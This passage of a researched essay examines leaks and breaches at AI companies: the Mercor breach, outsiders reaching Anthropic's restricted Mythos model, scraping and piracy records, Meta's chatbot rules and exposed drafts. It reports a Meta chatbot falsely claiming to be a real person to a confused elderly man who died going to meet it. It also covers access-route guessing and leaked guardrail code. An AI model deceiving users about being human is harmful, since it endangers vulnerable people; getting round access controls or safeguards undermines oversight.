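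The intruder reportedly entered with a stolen login for the private network that connects Mercor's staff to its systems (Hartman 2026, *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign*). In other break-ins that Wiz investigated, TeamPCP checked which stolen passwords still worked, then began exploring the victim's systems within 24 hours. Mercor was the first organisation to publicly acknowledge being a victim of TeamPCP's campaign.

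### What Lapsus$ claimed and what Mercor confirmed

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then announced that it had Mercor's data. Security researchers believe it was working with TeamPCP, which had said publicly that it wanted to team up with extortion groups. Lapsus$ posted samples on its website and, according to The Next Web, began auctioning the rest. Neither group claimed a political motive.

| Question | What Lapsus$ or the lawsuits claimed | What Mercor confirmed |
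|---|---|---|
| How much data did the intruder take? | Up to four terabytes | The intruder downloaded data; Mercor gave no amount |
| What did the data contain? | 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents | Sensitive information on some experts; "very limited" customer information; no employee data |
| How many people did it affect? | More than 40,000 | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |

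The two columns conflict less than they seem to. Forty thousand people would be 0.8 per cent of five million, which Mercor could fairly call a very limited subset. The gang's figures add up to 4.15 terabytes, which the intruder could have copied in the seven days of access at a steady 55 megabits a second. However, Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, wrote that Lapsus$ claimed only hundreds of gigabytes. Mercor did not answer her questions about the gang.

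The samples are better evidence that the gang had some real material. They appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. But they don't establish that the rest of the material was real, and extortionists have reason to exaggerate.

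The gang's list of what it took does not mention customers' training data. The fear that Mercor had lost its customers' training secrets came from a report in Wired and from Mercor's position in the industry. The fear was reasonable, because Mercor's code or messages could easily reveal how a customer chooses and grades its data. Mercor (2026) gave a plausible explanation for the limited damage, writing that many customers run the work on their own platforms, so much of the material never enters Mercor's systems.

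Mercor also wrote that it had quickly discovered and contained the activity. According to its notice, the intruder had access for up to seven days, which is short compared with many break-ins. Mercor emailed its experts about the incident in early April. On 25 and 26 June, nearly three months after the access ended, it told the affected people which of their details the intruder had taken and offered them two years of credit monitoring.

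### Meta's pause, the lawsuits and a higher valuation

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days of the news. It said nothing publicly at first, but a spokesperson later confirmed the pause and said Meta was investigating, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Only teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Meta has ended the relationship. Other reports from July describe an indefinite suspension.

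OpenAI said in April that it was investigating, but it did not pause its projects. Anthropic did not comment publicly on its exposure, and The Next Web reported that Google was assessing the extent of the breach. No customer has published its findings. Mercor wrote in June that it had shared findings with each customer and that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in the previous few months. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a frontier lab.

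Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. HR Dive counted at least four proposed class actions in federal court in Northern California that month, and by 23 April the Wall Street Journal had counted at least seven suits. The plaintiffs allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. They also make accusations about Mercor's ordinary business, including that it monitored contractors' computers, shared the results with clients and trained clients' models on material that may have belonged to other companies. Mercor called the claims speculative and said it complies with the law.

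One suit also names LiteLLM and another supplier, Delve. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI talent recruiter Mercor hit with suit over March data breach*, it is apparently only the second federal suit to use a 2020 Illinois law on employers who analyse video interviews with AI. The contractors may struggle to keep their cases in court, because Mercor's worker agreement requires disputes to go to private arbitration. For that reason, ClaimsHero, which is recruiting claimants and would earn a share of anything they win, is bringing individual arbitration claims.

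The breach did little visible harm to Mercor's business. In July its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said annualised revenue had reached $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier. Outlook Business reported in *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* that contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what Mercor bills, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were still customers. On 10 November Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026).

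The Mercor breach suggests that attacking suppliers is a poor way for campaigners to hurt AI developers. The developers needed the expert data and mostly kept buying it, while contractors had personal details stolen that they cannot replace. The most damaging accusations against Mercor did not depend on the stolen files, because contractors could describe much of the monitoring from their own experience.

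### From Mercor's data to a restricted Anthropic model

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. One forum member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's access, then guessed the model's location from details exposed in the Mercor breach. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, these details included the naming formats Anthropic had used for earlier models.

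Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the company had no sign of the activity spreading beyond the supplier. The screenshots and live demonstration from Bloomberg's source are good evidence that the group could use the model, but they don't establish how the group found it. The link to Mercor therefore rests on one person's account, as does the claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

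If the account is right, the Mercor leak helped the group reach Anthropic's model, but the contractor's login mattered more. Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio said the break-in took "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". Only the URL pattern came from Mercor, and the group might have learned it elsewhere. It could use the model but did not get the weights, and Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the route.

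The episode still shows why "very limited" is a poor measure of damage, because a naming pattern is a few words long and someone reviewing stolen files for sensitive customer information could easily miss it. If the pattern did come from Mercor's stolen data, then some of that data, or knowledge of its contents, had spread beyond the thieves within weeks. The group that gained access to Mythos said that it avoided hacking tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic would not notice it. In *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner of Contrast Security says that thousands of people probably had access at the companies Anthropic had approved, which made a leak almost inevitable.

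### Runway's spreadsheet and Nvidia's messages

Two leaks from 2024 show that a short record of where data came from can matter more than the data. In both, 404 Media reporters obtained internal documents about video that AI developers had copied, but none of the video.

A former employee of Runway, which makes software that generates video, gave 404 Media a company spreadsheet that became the basis for its article *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission*. The spreadsheet listed YouTube channels belonging to Disney, Netflix, Pixar, Sony, The New Yorker and many others, including popular individual creators. VentureBeat's *Runway faces backlash after report of copying AI video training data* describes the spreadsheet as a plan to sort, label and train on the channels' videos. The former employee said that Runway then downloaded the videos in a way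 meant to avoid detection.

YouTube referred reporters to an earlier statement that training AI on its videos would be a "clear violation" of its terms, according to Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on ‘thousands’ of YouTube videos*. Creators complained, but within two months the studio Lionsgate had agreed to let Runway train a model on the studio's films and television programmes.

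The Nvidia leak was larger. 404 Media's *Leaked Documents Show Nvidia Scraping ‘A Human Lifetime’ of Videos Per Day* drew on emails, documents and Slack messages about Cosmos, Nvidia's then-unreleased video model. The title refers to the amount of video the team wanted to process each day. An 80-year lifetime is about 700,000 hours, which would take up 700 terabytes at 1,000 hours per terabyte. That much video would be impractical for a leaker to copy, but the messages describing it would fit on a memory stick.

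The programmer Simon Willison (2024) found it unsurprising that a company would copy unlicensed video. He was more interested in evidence of what training teams care about, such as an email comparing the footage collected so far with the mix the team wanted, which a rival might also find useful. The important messages for copyright owners were those in which managers told employees who had raised legal concerns that the company's top leadership had approved the project. Nvidia said that it was complying with copyright law.

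Within days, a YouTube creator, David Millette, sued Nvidia for unjust enrichment and unfair competition, 404 Media reported. In November 2025, more than a year after the leak, the owners of three other channels, including H3H3 Productions, filed a proposed class action against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) reports that the complaint cites the leaked messages and accuses Nvidia of illegally bypassing YouTube's protections against copying.

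US law treats getting around such protections as a separate violation from copying, and courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each act. Outsiders could not easily have used Cosmos, or even its training data, to work out how Nvidia collected its videos. They learned it from discussions among staff about the company's methods. A plaintiff must also make a plausible claim before a court will order the other side to hand over documents, and xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI failed at this point. A leaked message can get a plaintiff past that stage, and the plaintiff can then demand the originals.

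### What courts released about pirated books

Authors suing AI companies have obtained similar records through the courts. In January 2025 a federal court in California unsealed filings in a suit against Meta by Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and other authors. According to a Meta memo, its AI team had received approval to use Library Genesis, a large online collection of pirated books, after raising the question with "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. An engineer said it did not feel right to download pirated files on a company laptop. Staff also warned that press coverage of Meta's use of a dataset it knew to be pirated could weaken the company's position with regulators.

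The authors' lawyers later said Meta had downloaded 81.7 terabytes through one piracy site. Anyone could have downloaded the same books there, so only the memo was worth keeping secret.

The messages embarrassed Meta, but the authors still lost their main claim. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria held that training on their books was fair use, which permits some copying without permission, because they had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed sales of the books. He stressed that his ruling covered only the 13 authors in the case. He left open a claim that Meta had also distributed books, since its download method can upload pieces to other people at the same time.

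Anthropic fared worse, although Judge William Alsup ruled the same week that its training was fair use. He found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a permanent library, which he held fair use did not excuse. He quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books properly.

Three months later Alsup gave preliminary approval to a settlement in which Anthropic agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books. To decide who would be paid, the two sides had to make a list of titles by matching the catalogues of the pirated files against copyright registrations. At 200 bytes a title, the list would take up about 100 megabytes.

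A few messages showing that employees knew they were breaking the law could also greatly increase the damages in a copyright case. US courts can award between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the lowest award would be about $360 million and the highest about $72 billion.

OpenAI has fought in court to keep internal messages about its training data confidential. In 2022 it deleted two datasets of books from Library Genesis, and it at first told a federal court in New York that it had done so because it was not using them. It later argued that its reasons were protected by attorney-client privilege. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give internal messages about the deletion to lawyers for the authors suing it, and OpenAI said that it would appeal. The public sees messages disclosed this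 way only if someone files them in court without a seal.

Records of lawful conduct can still be embarrassing. Files unsealed in the Anthropic case in January 2026 described Project Panama, in which the company bought printed books, cut off their spines and scanned the pages. Staff wrote in a planning document that they did not want people to know about it. Alsup had already held that scanning purchased books was lawful, so Anthropic was probably worried about how the project would look.

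### Which of these an outsider could get

A hacktivist has little chance of copying an AI company's raw training data, which would take years to download over a home connection. They also have little reason to try, because much of the material is already on the public internet.

Judging by Mercor's case, capable criminals can get hold of post-training data. The attackers poisoned a widely used program, which takes rarer skill than using a stolen password. A later intruder may not need that skill. Hartman mentions that a criminal forum distributed stolen credentials to about 300,000 users during the campaign, and an activist among them could have tried the passwords. But the activist could have entered only the companies those passwords opened, and might have found little post-training data there. A thief who breaks into a supplier finds fewer tasks and answers if customers make the supplier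 work on their own platforms, as many of Mercor's customers do.

Contractor files are easier to find at a supplier, which needs them to check its contractors' identities and process their pay. Of everything a company like Mercor holds, these files are probably the most exposed and the least useful to someone campaigning against AI developers.

AI companies usually keep their source lists, and messages about them, on their own systems, where they are about as easy to reach as any other staff messages. A former Runway employee already had the company's spreadsheet of sources, so no hack was needed. The EU's AI Act now requires the developers it covers to publish a summary of their training content, including the names of the websites that supplied most of the scraped text. It does not require them to list individual books or publish what their staff said about copying them.

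Once an AI company expects a lawsuit over its training data, US courts require it to preserve records of where the data came from. It can't safely delete these records to protect them from hackers, as it can with other old files. It may have to keep its most damaging messages for years, along with copies for its lawyers and the outside firms that search documents for them.

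## Safety documents and unpublished drafts

A company's safety documents show what it knew about the dangers of its models, and most readers could follow them without technical training. A campaigner who suspects a company of recklessness would probably learn more from these documents than from anything else the company holds, unless it has already published the same facts.

### What companies publish and what they keep back

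A leak of a company's safety documents adds only what its official reports leave out. The largest developers issue a system card (Google calls it a model card) with each major new model, describing how they tested it and what they found. SB 53 also requires them to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice send a fuller report to European regulators.

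| Type of document | Example | What companies usually publish | What a leak could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct rules for models | How far a chatbot may go in a romantic role play | General principles, sometimes at length | Rulings on particular cases, exceptions, earlier versions |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | How much a model helped beginners with a risky biology task | Summary results for released models | Results for unreleased models, disputes over what a result means |
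| Incident records | A test model that entered a system without permission | A few chosen cases | How many incidents there were and when managers learned of each |
| Descriptions of safeguards | How a filter decides which requests to block | An outline | Exact settings and known gaps |
| Drafts of public statements | An announcement of a model still in testing | The final version | Plans, and warnings that someone cut |

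OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe at length how the companies want their models to behave. The people who grade a model's answers also need rulings on hundreds of difficult cases, and companies rarely publish those rulings. Willison (2025) called internal rules of this kind some of the best documentation of how an AI system can be expected to behave. He understood why a company would keep them confidential but wished AI companies were more open about them.

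The public learns least about incidents. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services but exempts those reports from public-records requests. Because the act focuses on catastrophes, a company would not normally have to report a chatbot's harmful conversations with a single teenager.

Leaked test results are more likely to disappoint a hacktivist, because companies often announce alarming ones themselves. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had classed as "high capability" in cybersecurity. After that announcement, a stolen memo about the decision would have revealed little. A leaked result matters most when it contradicts what the company told the public.

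### Meta's rules for chatbots

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what Meta's staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Global News republished the Reuters story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

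Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Under an exception to Meta's ban on hate speech, a chatbot could write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. It could also write a false story about a living person if it added a disclaimer. Meta noted in the document that the standards did not necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers.

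Reuters published a second story that day, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* among the work that won the two reporters a prize. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had become confused after a stroke, died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real and given him an address. Horwitz found nothing in Meta's rules to stop a chatbot from claiming to be a person or suggesting a meeting. The family supplied the chat transcripts. Without them, the rules would have shown readers what Meta permitted, but not whether any chatbot had behaved that way or whether anyone had come to harm.

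Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He admitted that Meta had not consistently enforced its ban on such conversations. Meta did not change the provisions that allowed false information or romantic role play with adults, and it declined to share the revised document.

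Politicians reacted within a day. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, told Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the Senate subcommittee on crime, which Hawley chaired, was opening an investigation. The senator gave Meta until 19 September to produce every draft and version of the standards, its safeguard specifications and their known gaps, its red-team reports (accounts of staff trying to make the models misbehave), its incident logs, and drafts of its public statements on child safety. He also wanted documents showing who had decided to change the rules, and when. Hacktivists looking for Meta's safety documents would probably want much of the same material. Senator Markey, in *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, again urged the company to keep minors off its chatbots altogether.

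On 25 August a coalition of 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and 12 other AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warning them to stop harming children. The letter also cited cases involving other companies' chatbots. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025) described Meta's documents as authorising chatbots to "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The quoted words match Reuters' summary of the rules, but the age apparently came from a separate example about a remark on a child's body. Within 11 days, the description already differed from Reuters' careful, publicly available account. The difference hardly helped Meta, because the original rules were bad enough.

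### How far the leak changed Meta's policies

Meta deleted the passages about children in direct response to Reuters. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* describes the temporary measures Meta announced next. The company would train its chatbots not to flirt with minors or discuss self-harm with them, and would keep minors away from sexual role-play characters made by other users.

In October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. On 23 January 2026, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. Teenagers could still use the general assistant.

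The pause is harder to attribute to the leak. Meta gave the new version as its reason, and the company was also about to stand trial in New Mexico, where the attorney general had sued it in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Three days after Meta announced the pause, the state made public a filing that contained internal emails about the chatbots. The state had obtained the emails through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents.

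Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) describes the emails, which show a dispute within Meta over the policy. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic characters who were under 18, and the company's global safety head agreed. That March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the managers of the AI products had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. In October 2025 Meta announced controls close to those its staff had requested at least 19 months earlier.

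Stone accused the state of picking documents to suit its case. He pointed out that, according to the same documents, Zuckerberg thought younger users should not have access to explicit chatbots. Zuckerberg wrote none of the cited messages, so the evidence of what he wanted is second-hand.

On 6 August 2026 Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to bar New Mexico users under 18 from romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from prompting chatbots to simulate such interactions with a minor. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) lists these terms among many others, most of which concern social media. The order covers one state and gives Meta no deadline for the new measures, and the company said it would appeal, according to Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026).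 The leak led Meta to drop a rule within days but did not by itself produce a binding prohibition, and the nearest thing to one came from a lawsuit that was already under way.

### What Meta's case can show about a hacked document

The Reuters story is useful evidence about hacks, even though no hacker is known to have been involved, because the 200 pages would have read the same if somebody had stolen them. Hawley asked who approved the rules, not how Reuters came to see them. The document was also easy to use because it contained short, plain examples that a newspaper could print, and nothing that would expose customers or junior staff.

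The document was much easier to verify than a hacked file would have been. Meta confirmed it was real, and Hawley relied on that in his letter. A company facing an anonymous upload could decline to comment or suggest that someone had altered the file, and it could complain about the crime. Reuters also checked the rules against interviews with current and former employees and gave Meta time to respond, which is why Meta had removed the worst passages before most people read them. A hacktivist who took the file to a newspaper might get some of these benefits, though the reporters would have to decide whether to use stolen material. Meta's case doesn't show whether senators and attorneys general would have quoted a stolen file as readily.

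### The drafts that Anthropic left open

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed close to 3,000 unpublished files through the software that runs its website. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that the software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and that staff had apparently forgotten to mark some of them. Anyone with a little technical knowledge could request the files without logging in. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of the company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposure on 26 March, and the company closed public access to the files that day.

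Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up the software and said its AI tools had not caused the mistake. It described the files as early drafts that involved no customer data, core infrastructure or security architecture. Most were leftovers such as logos and banners, but a few were more private, including plans for a retreat for European chief executives at an English country house and an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave. Nobody has said how long the store was open or whether anyone else had copied it.

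The important file was a draft blog post announcing Claude Mythos. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and that it expected a wave of models that could exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond. It planned to give some organisations early access so they could use the model to strengthen their own code first. When Fortune asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing such a model with a few customers and called it a "step change".

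Investors sold shares in cybersecurity companies after the leak. By mid-afternoon in London on 27 March, CrowdStrike had fallen 5.4 per cent, Palo Alto Networks 5.5 per cent and Tenable 8.3 per cent, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *US cybersecurity stocks slide as Anthropic accidentally leaks details*. Analysts at the bank Berenberg doubted that the news justified the fall, since Claude could already help developers find and fix flaws in their code. Investors may have cared little that the news was leaked, since several of the same shares had dropped on 23 February after Anthropic openly launched a security feature, according to Quinn's *Claude’s Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling*. In both cases the losses fell on shareholders of other companies, so an activist who leaked such a draft to hurt Anthropic would have hurt them instead.

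The leak does not seem to have changed who got access to the model. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos to selected organisations, much as it had planned in the draft. It is unknown whether the leak affected the timing, because the press reports do not give the publication date written in the draft.

The leak may have affected the model's name. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported that one version of the post called the model Mythos and a second called it Capybara. In the second, someone had replaced the name in the title and main text but missed the subtitle, which suggests that Anthropic was trying out a change. Anthropic released the model as Mythos, the name the press had been using for days, though that could easily be a coincidence.

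Unlike Meta's rules, the draft did not reveal that the company had hidden anything, because Anthropic had written the warning for publication. A draft becomes damaging when the final version is milder, for instance if a sentence about a risk has been removed. That is presumably why Hawley asked Meta for drafts as well as finished statements.

### Documents that prove a danger and could add to it

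Neither Meta's rules nor the Mythos draft would have helped anyone cause serious harm. A leak that came closer to doing so followed within days, when Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool, Claude Code. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, this code surrounds the model and supplies some of its instructions and guardrails. Paz thought that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards. Anthropic said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or passwords. The model's weights did not leak either.

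The harder case is a document that proves a company hid a danger and also contains details that would help someone cause it. For example, a company might state in a system card that its new model gives beginners no meaningful help with biological weapons, while an internal report from a month earlier records the opposite and includes the testers' questions, the model's answers and the wording that got past the safeguards.

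Publishing a leaked safety report could force the company to withdraw or repair a dangerous model, and alert other developers to look for the same problem in their own. It could also expose violations of SB 53, which forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation. But the most convincing evidence of the danger could also show readers with bad intentions which model to ask, what to ask it and how.

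In an unpublished safety report, the proof of concealment is usually separate from the dangerous details. The conclusion, date and list of recipients show that the company knew about the findings, and they don't explain how to make anything dangerous. The test transcripts show that the testers were right, but they contain nearly all the dangerous details.

Some hazards are also temporary. If the report describes a gap in the safeguards of a model that runs only on the company's own machines, the company can close the gap, and the description then loses most of its value to an attacker. Warning the company before publishing, as Wiz did with DeepSeek's database, would remove much of the risk. A warning does not help with instructions for a weapon, which remain useful for as long as they are correct. It also helps little if anyone can download the model, since the company cannot repair copies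 people already have.

In the invented case, redacting the transcripts would still let readers compare the testers' conclusion with the company's contrary statement, which is most of what a journalist or a court would need. But readers could no longer judge how serious the danger was, so if the company said that the testers had overreacted, nobody outside could contradict it.

A hacktivist is also poorly equipped to redact a document. Only a biologist can judge which sentences in a biology report are harmless, and a clue can be very short, like the naming pattern that reportedly helped outsiders find Mythos. Even a perfectly redacted report would show that there is a way past the safeguards, which may encourage people to look for it. The hacktivist would still have the full copy, probably on a computer less secure than the company's. A newspaper that consulted outside experts, as Fortune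 did with Pauwels, could make these decisions more safely.

Some Anthropic employees can check the redactions in the company's Risk Reports, but nobody can check a leaker's redactions unless a trusted outsider also has the full document.

A regulator could be that outsider. It can read the transcripts with experts present and demand the originals from the company, which settles whether the leaked copy is genuine, while the public never sees the dangerous pages. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers. But the act defines such incidents narrowly, mostly as events in which somebody has come to harm or a model has escaped control. A bad test result that a company kept quiet might not qualify, although a false public statement about it could still interest the state's attorney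 general. (Employees have further legal routes that a hacker lacks.)

The weakness of confidential disclosure is that the public may never learn what the regulator found. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta's August 2026 settlement with 52 attorneys general, which covers social media design, gives an independent auditor access to the company's internal documents and data. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents could not judge the evidence for themselves. A regulator that is short of staff or reluctant to confront a company could also fail to act on the report.

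Publishing the redacted conclusion in a newspaper and giving the regulator the full report would make up for some of these faults. Officials would find it harder to ignore the evidence, and they could confirm or deny that the redacted pages supported the story. The company would lose its easiest reply, that the leaker had used the redactions to hide something. The danger would still be greater than if nobody had copied the report, because more copies would exist and the regulator could be hacked too.

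Some documents cannot be divided in this way. If the only evidence is a log of dangerous answers, and no memo shows that anyone at the company had read it, redacting the dangerous material also removes the proof. Only someone allowed to read the whole log could then tell whether the company had hidden anything.

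## What publishing stolen material can achieve

Publishing an AI company's private files usually embarrasses the company, but it may change nothing else. A leak can have five larger effects: it can create a scandal, give evidence to courts and regulators, drive away customers or partners, give knowledge to rivals, or make the company so guarded that it works less well. Each depends on different conditions, and one leak can have several effects, including some that the person who published it would not want.

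### Scandals, and the story about the hacker

A leak creates a scandal when it shows that somebody has behaved much worse than they claimed, or than others expected. Readers have to understand the difference quickly and care about it, and journalists have to write mainly about the documents. The leak of Meta's chatbot rules met these conditions, partly because there was no hacker for the company to talk about instead.

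Shires (2020), in *The Simulation of Scandal*, studied four operations that hit politically connected people in the United States between October 2016 and January 2019. He kept to one country and a short period to try to hold politics and the press roughly constant. Governments in the Gulf were publicly accused in all four cases, and Iran or Russia was also accused in two of them. Every accused government denied involvement.

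| Target | What came out | Who got the blame | What headlines stressed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farhad Azima, aviation businessman | Emails and files on his business dealings | United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Iran | Evenly split | Lost a $4 million court case |
| Yusuf Al-Otaiba, UAE ambassador | Emails on lobbying and his private life | Qatar or Russia | The contents | Brief exclusion from lobbying circles |
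| Elliott Broidy, Republican lobbyist | Emails on his business with Gulf governments | Qatar | Evenly split | Brief exclusion from lobbying circles |
| Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | Texts and photos about an affair | Saudi Arabia | The hack | Upheaval at home, no loss of influence |

To measure the coverage, Shires searched Google for each case in June 2019 and took the top 50 results (Azima's had only 31). He plotted their dates and judged from each headline whether the article put the hack or the leaked contents first. Coverage came in bursts of a few days, with a new burst whenever the leakers released more documents.

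The subject of the leak did not explain the difference in headlines. The Al-Otaiba and Bezos leaks both concerned the target's sex life, and the press treated them in opposite ways. Shires found the target's response more telling. Al-Otaiba mostly played down his emails, and the headlines stayed on them. Bezos published the embarrassing facts himself, accused the tabloid that had them of blackmail and hired investigators, so the story became a hunt for whoever had got into his phone. (The Wall Street Journal argued that his partner's brother had supplied the texts, in which case the scandal about the hack may have outgrown any hack.)

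Shires also thought that a leaker who poses as an activist draws attention to the documents, even when few people believe the pose. Al-Otaiba's and Broidy's leakers both posed as activists, and those two cases had the most coverage of the documents' contents. But Broidy's headlines still split evenly, perhaps because he fought back with lawsuits. Four cases and a judgement about headlines are not enough to separate the two explanations.

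Shires calls such an operation a "simulation of scandal". The leaker stages the events that normally accompany a scandal, such as a release of secrets followed by accusations in the press, to make the public condemn a chosen target. The documents may be genuine. The target can then stage a rival scandal about the hacking that exposes the leaker instead. Shires took the idea partly from the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard, who thought Watergate had succeeded in imposing the idea that it was a scandal.

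An AI company could easily change the subject in this way, because governments already worry about foreign states stealing AI technology. It could talk about Chinese spies or a jealous competitor before anyone knew who was responsible. When Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems, one headline introduced the start-up by its link to Elon Musk.

### What the effective older hacks had in common

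Three of the cases that Coleman records ended badly for the target. Emails from the law firm ACS:Law showed that it had recklessly accused people of piracy, many of them poor. The British authorities fined the firm for failing to protect personal data, and it closed. HBGary Federal's emails contained a plan to attack WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents, and to smear a journalist who supported it. The chief executive resigned and the company soon ceased to exist. Hacking Team's emails proved that it sold spyware to repressive governments, as reporters had already suspected. A year later, the company lost its licence to export outside the European Union.

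After the Sony Pictures hack, by contrast, journalists wrote mostly about the intruders and their motives, although some used the emails for celebrity gossip or to report pay gaps by gender and race. Coleman mentions no penalty or closure.

In the effective cases, the documents confirmed a wrong that people already suspected. This was most true of Hacking Team and least true of HBGary Federal, where the plan against WikiLeaks was news. The targets were also small firms, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much more like Sony. In two cases an authority had a specific power to use against the firm, but even then, ACS:Law was fined for the poor security behind the leak, not for its letters.

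A leak that confirms a suspicion can also have little effect on public opinion. In 2010 WikiLeaks released military records from Afghanistan and Iraq and began publishing a quarter of a million American diplomatic cables. The law professor Alasdair Roberts reported in *The WikiLeaks Illusion* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2011) that American opinion on the Iraq war hardly moved and that some polls on the conduct of the Afghan war became more favourable. Almost 80 per cent of Americans disapproved of the releases. Roberts thought the documents contained roughly what people had already suspected and were prepared to tolerate. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler took more or less the opposite view of WikiLeaks' importance, according to the LSE Media Policy Project's *Wikileaks revisited* (2011).

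Coleman's cases and Roberts's argument are compatible if the effect of proof depends on the kind of suspicion it confirms. Proof helps when people would not tolerate what they suspect, or when an official can punish it. Most people who follow AI already assume that developers copied books and videos without permission, so another memo showing this would probably not shock them, though it could still be very useful to a copyright lawyer.

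### Evidence for courts and regulators

Leaked documents can serve as evidence even if they attract no public attention. They have to show that someone broke a rule that applied at the time, and a person or agency with the right to enforce that rule has to act before the legal deadline. A judge also has to admit the documents as evidence or order the company to produce the originals.

Azima's case met these conditions. It drew the least press coverage of the four cases Shires studied and had the most concrete result. Azima was in a dispute with the investment fund of Ras Al-Khaimah, one of the UAE's emirates, over the purchase of a hotel in Georgia. In May 2020 an English judge ordered him to pay the fund $4 million and said that the leaked material had been decisive. The judge also held that Azima had not proved that the fund was behind the hack. In 2021 the Court of Appeal ordered a new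 trial on that question.

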